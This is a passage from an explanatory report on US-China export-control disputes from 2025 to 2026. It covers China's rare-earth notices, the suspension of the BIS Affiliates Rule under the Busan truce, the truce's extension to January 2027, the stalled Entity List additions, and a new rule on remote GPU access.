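| No. 58 | Certain lithium batteries, graphite anode materials and equipment to make them | 8 November |
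| No. 61 | Rare-earth goods sold between countries outside China | Partly at once, the rest on 1 December |
| No. 62 | Technology for mining, refining and recycling rare earths and making magnets | At once |

Rare earths are a group of metals used in products such as magnets, lasers and chipmaking machines. China refines most of the world's supply. It had required export licenses for seven of the metals since April 2025, and Notice 57 raised the number to twelve.

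Notice 61 went furthest, because it applied to sellers with no presence in China. A foreign company would need a Chinese license to export certain foreign-made goods, such as magnets, to a third country if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. It would also need one for listed goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, even if the metal came from elsewhere. This second test resembles the US foreign direct product rule. The notice also covered the resale abroad of listed goods that came from China. This part took effect immediately.

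Lam Research warned investors in its October filing that the controls might require it to get Chinese licenses for some products it makes outside China. Lam could therefore have needed both a US license, because of its customer's ownership, and a Chinese license, because of its machine's contents.

Notice 61 contained a 50 percent ownership test. MOFCOM said it would in principle refuse licenses for exports to foreign military users and to parties on its export-control and watch lists, including subsidiaries and branches in which those parties held 50 percent or more. The threshold was the same as BIS's, but the test was much narrower because it was part of the licensing policy for one group of goods, whereas BIS's test applied across whole lists of restricted parties. The notice also did not explain how to add up stakes held by several listed owners.

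In addition to its ownership-based reviews, MOFCOM said it would decide case by case on exports for making or developing advanced chips (logic chips at 14 nanometers or below and memory chips with 256 or more layers), and for research on artificial intelligence with potential military uses. This gave Beijing discretion over the supply chains of leading chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

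### Other measures and the tariff threat

China also acted outside export controls. It added foreign companies to its unreliable entity list, which can bar them from trade and investment in China. In its headline, Caixin called the move a countermeasure and singled out US drone-technology firms. China also listed TechInsights, a Canadian firm known for taking apart Huawei's chips. On 10 October China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into the US chip designer Qualcomm over its purchase of the Israeli company Autotalks, and the transport ministry announced port fees on American ships from 14 October. The port fees were a response to US fees on Chinese ships due to start the same day, rather than to the Affiliates Rule.

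President Trump responded on 10 October by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, together with export controls on "any and all critical software". Neither took effect, because the two governments reached an agreement first. China suspended the notices of 9 October before most of Notice 61 came into force.

### Did the rule provoke the controls?

Beijing based its case on what it thought the two sides had settled in Madrid in mid-September. In a statement on 12 October, MOFCOM said that the United States had introduced a series of restrictions in the weeks since those talks, including the Affiliates Rule. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, wrote that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to have promised in Madrid that Washington would impose no new technology restrictions, though it would not lift old ones. It also cited press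 reports that the White House had told the Commerce Department to hold back during the talks.

That evidence is suggestive but secondhand. The two governments published no text from Madrid containing such a promise, and "seems to have said" is Geopolitechs' wording. The newsletter also raised the possibility that different US agencies were working at cross-purposes. Whatever Bessent said, Chinese officials had reason to be surprised by a major new rule two weeks after talks that both sides had described as productive.

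US officials, including Bessent, rejected the claim that China was retaliating. They argued that China must have prepared such elaborate controls well before 29 September and was using the rule as an excuse. The notices support the claim of earlier preparation. They define products by technical specifications across several industries, which would be hard to draft in ten days, and they build on April's rare earth licensing system. Chinese regulations in force since December 2024 also already gave MOFCOM authority over some goods made abroad.

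MOFCOM's explanation on 9 October also fits the American account. The ministry said it was imposing the rare-earth controls because foreign organizations had passed Chinese materials to military users, harming China's security. It did not present the controls as a response to BIS. The link to US measures became prominent three days later, after Trump's tariff threat.

But long preparation does not rule out retaliation. BIS had debated an ownership rule for some time before issuing it, and a government can keep a measure ready until it has a reason to use it. MOFCOM had promised countermeasures on 29 September, and ten days was long enough to add a 50 percent clause to a notice that was otherwise finished. The start dates also left room to bargain, since four of the notices would have taken effect two days before the US-China tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November. Most likely, China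 had already drafted most of the controls, and the rule, followed by the October listings, affected when it published them. Only Chinese officials could say how much the rule mattered compared with the port fees and the approaching meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping.

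## The suspension, from November 2025 to December 2026

The two governments worked out a settlement in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. MOFCOM had announced that Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead a delegation to Malaysia from 24 to 27 October 2025, after a video call with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The law firm Pillsbury lists export controls, Trump's threatened 100 percent tariff, rare earths, port fees and farm purchases among the subjects of the talks. Trump and Xi concluded the deal at a meeting in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

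### Two accounts of one deal

MOFCOM described a direct exchange in which the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for one year and China would do the same with its export controls of 9 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), a fact sheet of 1 November, includes both promises but does not link them. It lists China's among Chinese actions and the suspension of the rule among American ones, next to tariff cuts and a pause in port fees. The difference could matter if the United States brings the rule back, because on MOFCOM's account that would give China grounds to restore its October controls.

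The accounts also differ in what they include.

| Subject | White House | MOFCOM |
|---|---|---|
| China's controls of 9 October | Suspended, with no end date | Suspended for one year, with details still to be worked out |
| China's earlier mineral controls | General licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | No mention |
| Soybeans | At least 12 million tons in the last two months of 2025, then 25 million a year through 2028 | More farm trade, no figures |
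| Nexperia | China will ensure that trade from its Chinese plants resumes | No company named, only "individual cases" |
| Chinese investigations of US chip companies | China will end them | No mention |
| TikTok | No mention | China will "properly resolve issues" with the US side |

The two governments' accounts differ most on minerals. The White House wrote that the general licenses amounted to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". MOFCOM promised only to suspend the October measures, which would leave its April 2025 rare-earth licensing in place. Later events fit MOFCOM's version better. In September 2026, US officials were still complaining that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

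### What the stay did

BIS carried out the American promise on 10 November 2025 with a stay, which leaves a rule in place but without effect until a stated date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended every change that the Affiliates Rule had made to the EAR, including the ownership test for all three groups of listed parties, Red Flag 29, and the temporary general license.

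The suspension was broader than the deal required. The deal was with China, and MOFCOM's text mentioned only the Entity List, but BIS suspended the whole rule for every country. The rule therefore also stopped applying to any Dubai firm owned by a listed Russian company, although Russia had given nothing in return. BIS gave no reason for not limiting the suspension to Chinese parties.

The legally distinct standard applied again from 10 November. Shanghai Biren Semiconductor, the subsidiary that Biren set up after it was listed, could once more buy US goods without the license its parent needed. Exporters still had several duties toward such firms:

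- They could not use an unlisted subsidiary to supply its listed parent. If they knew that the goods would go on to the parent, they needed a license.
- They still had to identify military end users that no list names.
- They still had to comply with OFAC's 50 percent rule.

The stay was not retroactive, so an exporter that had sold to a covered affiliate without a required license between 29 September and 9 November had still broken the rule. The stay's effect on the foreign branches of listed companies is less clear. ArentFox Schiff had found the restrictions on branches only in BIS's explanatory material, but the stay suspended the changes to the regulations, and BIS did not mention branches in it.

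The same provisions would apply again from 10 November 2026, without new rulemaking, unless BIS extended the stay. BIS expected to receive 245 fewer license applications during the year, the same number it had expected the rule to add.

Beijing treated the rule's return as an open question. A MOFCOM spokesperson called the stay "an important step" and said the two countries would keep discussing what should follow it, as Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025) reports. Washington had some leverage in those discussions because the rule would return automatically if they failed, and China's own one-year suspension gave Beijing the same leverage.

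### The argument over the exchange

The case against the deal is that the United States gave up a security measure for commercial relief. Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had himself said in September 2025 that the gap in the old rules allowed exports that harmed national security. Six weeks later, BIS reopened the gap without finding that the danger had passed. In the notice, it said only that it would "continue to evaluate" the security interests involved. McCaul and Heid had argued for an ownership rule on the same grounds long before the deal.

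A related objection is that if China can get a US export control lifted by restricting minerals, it has reason to restrict them again, and its suspended controls are ready for use.

The White House said the deal "safeguards U.S. economic strength and national security". Its case rests largely on China's hold on rare earths. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes how China's April 2025 licensing rules had already disrupted supplies and threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. China's October controls would have gone much further. The deal also spared American suppliers the losses that Applied Materials and Lam Research had forecast.

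Defenders can add that the United States gave up little permanently. The suspension had an end date, and BIS could still list any dangerous subsidiary by name, as it had done for years. On the two measures that MOFCOM paired, both countries returned to their positions of 28 September.

That defense depends on BIS actually using its power to list companies by name, and in the months that followed it did not.

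### A list without new names

On 16 June 2026 Reuters reported that the administration was holding off on adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), the interagency committee had approved the additions in 2025, but Commerce had not acted on them.

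*美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (Qi, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report, gives more detail. One source told Reuters that Kessler had been trying since late 2025 to keep Chinese companies off the list to avoid worsening trade tensions. Others said the approved companies included AI developers and makers of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said the United States had added nothing to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. BIS did not respond directly to the report but said it routinely used the Entity List among other tools.

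BIS added no Chinese companies to the Entity List in the first seven months of the truce. Neither government's account of the Busan deal includes a promise to stop listing companies, and the evidence about why the listings stopped comes from unnamed sources. But paperwork is hard to accept as the reason for such a long gap, because the committee had already voted.

The freeze on new listings means the United States appears to have given up more in the deal than the ownership rule alone. With the rule suspended, BIS could restrict subsidiaries under the Entity List only by listing them one by one, and it was not doing that either. The freeze would also weaken the rule if the rule returned, because an ownership test covers only firms owned by listed parties. DeepSeek's subsidiaries, for example, would remain unrestricted for as long as DeepSeek and its owners stayed off the lists.

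The freeze does not test Axelrod's prediction that an ownership rule could make agencies more reluctant to add companies to the Entity List. The committee approved these companies for listing, and the rule was not in force while Commerce held the listings back.

The Chinese government welcomed the pause but did not accept the Entity List. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026).

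Not every part of the US government showed the same restraint. Shi (2026), in *How will the Pentagon's expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect Xi's US*, reports that the Pentagon expanded its separate list of Chinese companies in the same month. That list does not itself impose an export license requirement, and the Affiliates Rule does not use it.

### Two more months

After meeting He Lifeng, Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the truce would run until 10 January 2027 instead of expiring in November. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he said they had met to see whether they could do "a bigger deal", but he did not promise one by the new date. He said China was buying soybeans as promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods.

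Xi visited the White House the next day. The two sides agreed to discuss reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and China said the extension would create a stable environment for cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

On 9 November, the last day of the original suspension, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule suspended through 10 January 2027. BIS had said a year earlier that it would keep evaluating the risk from unlisted affiliates, but it reported no findings in the extension.

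BIS did not respond to the public comments on the rule, which included industry groups' requests for clearer ownership tests. It wrote in both notices that it had not considered the comments and would do so in later rulemakings.

China announced matching extensions the same day:

- **Export controls of October 2025.** MOFCOM extended the pause to 10 January in a short statement that gave no other details, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).
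- **Tariffs.** An additional 24 percent tariff on US goods stays suspended through 10 January, while a 10 percent tariff remains, as Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026) reports.
- **Export bans on 16 US entities.** China had barred sales of dual-use goods to them in April 2025. Sellers must still apply for a license during the suspension, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).
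- **Trade and investment bans on 11 US entities.** These were also from April 2025. Chinese companies must still apply to do business with them, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) explains.

The last two suspensions are more limited than the American one because China replaced bans with case-by-case approval, whereas BIS dropped the license requirement for covered affiliates altogether.

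### A different test for remote access

A week later BIS issued another rule aimed at Chinese companies' access to US technology through other countries. The rule, filed on 16 November 2026 and effective on 19 November, covers data centers that use advanced chips and rent out computing power over the internet. It requires a license for advanced computing items used in a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these customers are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is under such an embargo.

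This test does not depend on whether a company is listed or on adding up ownership shares. It covers DeepSeek because DeepSeek is based in China, whether or not BIS lists it. It also covers a Malaysian company whose ultimate parent is Chinese, even if no US list names anyone in the group. But the remote-access rule applies only to advanced computing, while the Affiliates Rule could restrict every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary laboratory supplies.

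The new rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying customers that have US headquarters or a US parent.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. That is unusual for an export control, and it makes it unlikely that the timing was due to a lack of coordination. The Treasury, under Bessent, was leading the trade talks while it wrote the rule. MOFCOM expressed "strong dissatisfaction" on 17 November, but the truce held.

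### Shenzhen and the January deadline

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. It was their third meeting of the year. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that both spoke warmly, but that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The two leaders also held talks with Russian President Vladimir Putin. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

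Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani before the summit that the main issue was what conditions would allow an extension beyond January, and that the two sides might negotiate until the deadline. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. By early December neither government had announced what would follow the truce.

If BIS does nothing, the Affiliates Rule will come back into force, probably on 11 January. In the first notice, BIS suspended the rule "until" 9 November 2026 and set its return for the next day. The extension uses the same wording, so 10 January should be the last day of the suspension.

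If the rule takes effect again after the suspension, exporters would have less protection than in September 2025. The temporary general license and the clause for goods in transit have both passed their end dates, and the extension does not renew them. Unless BIS sets new dates, the ownership test would apply in full from the first day.
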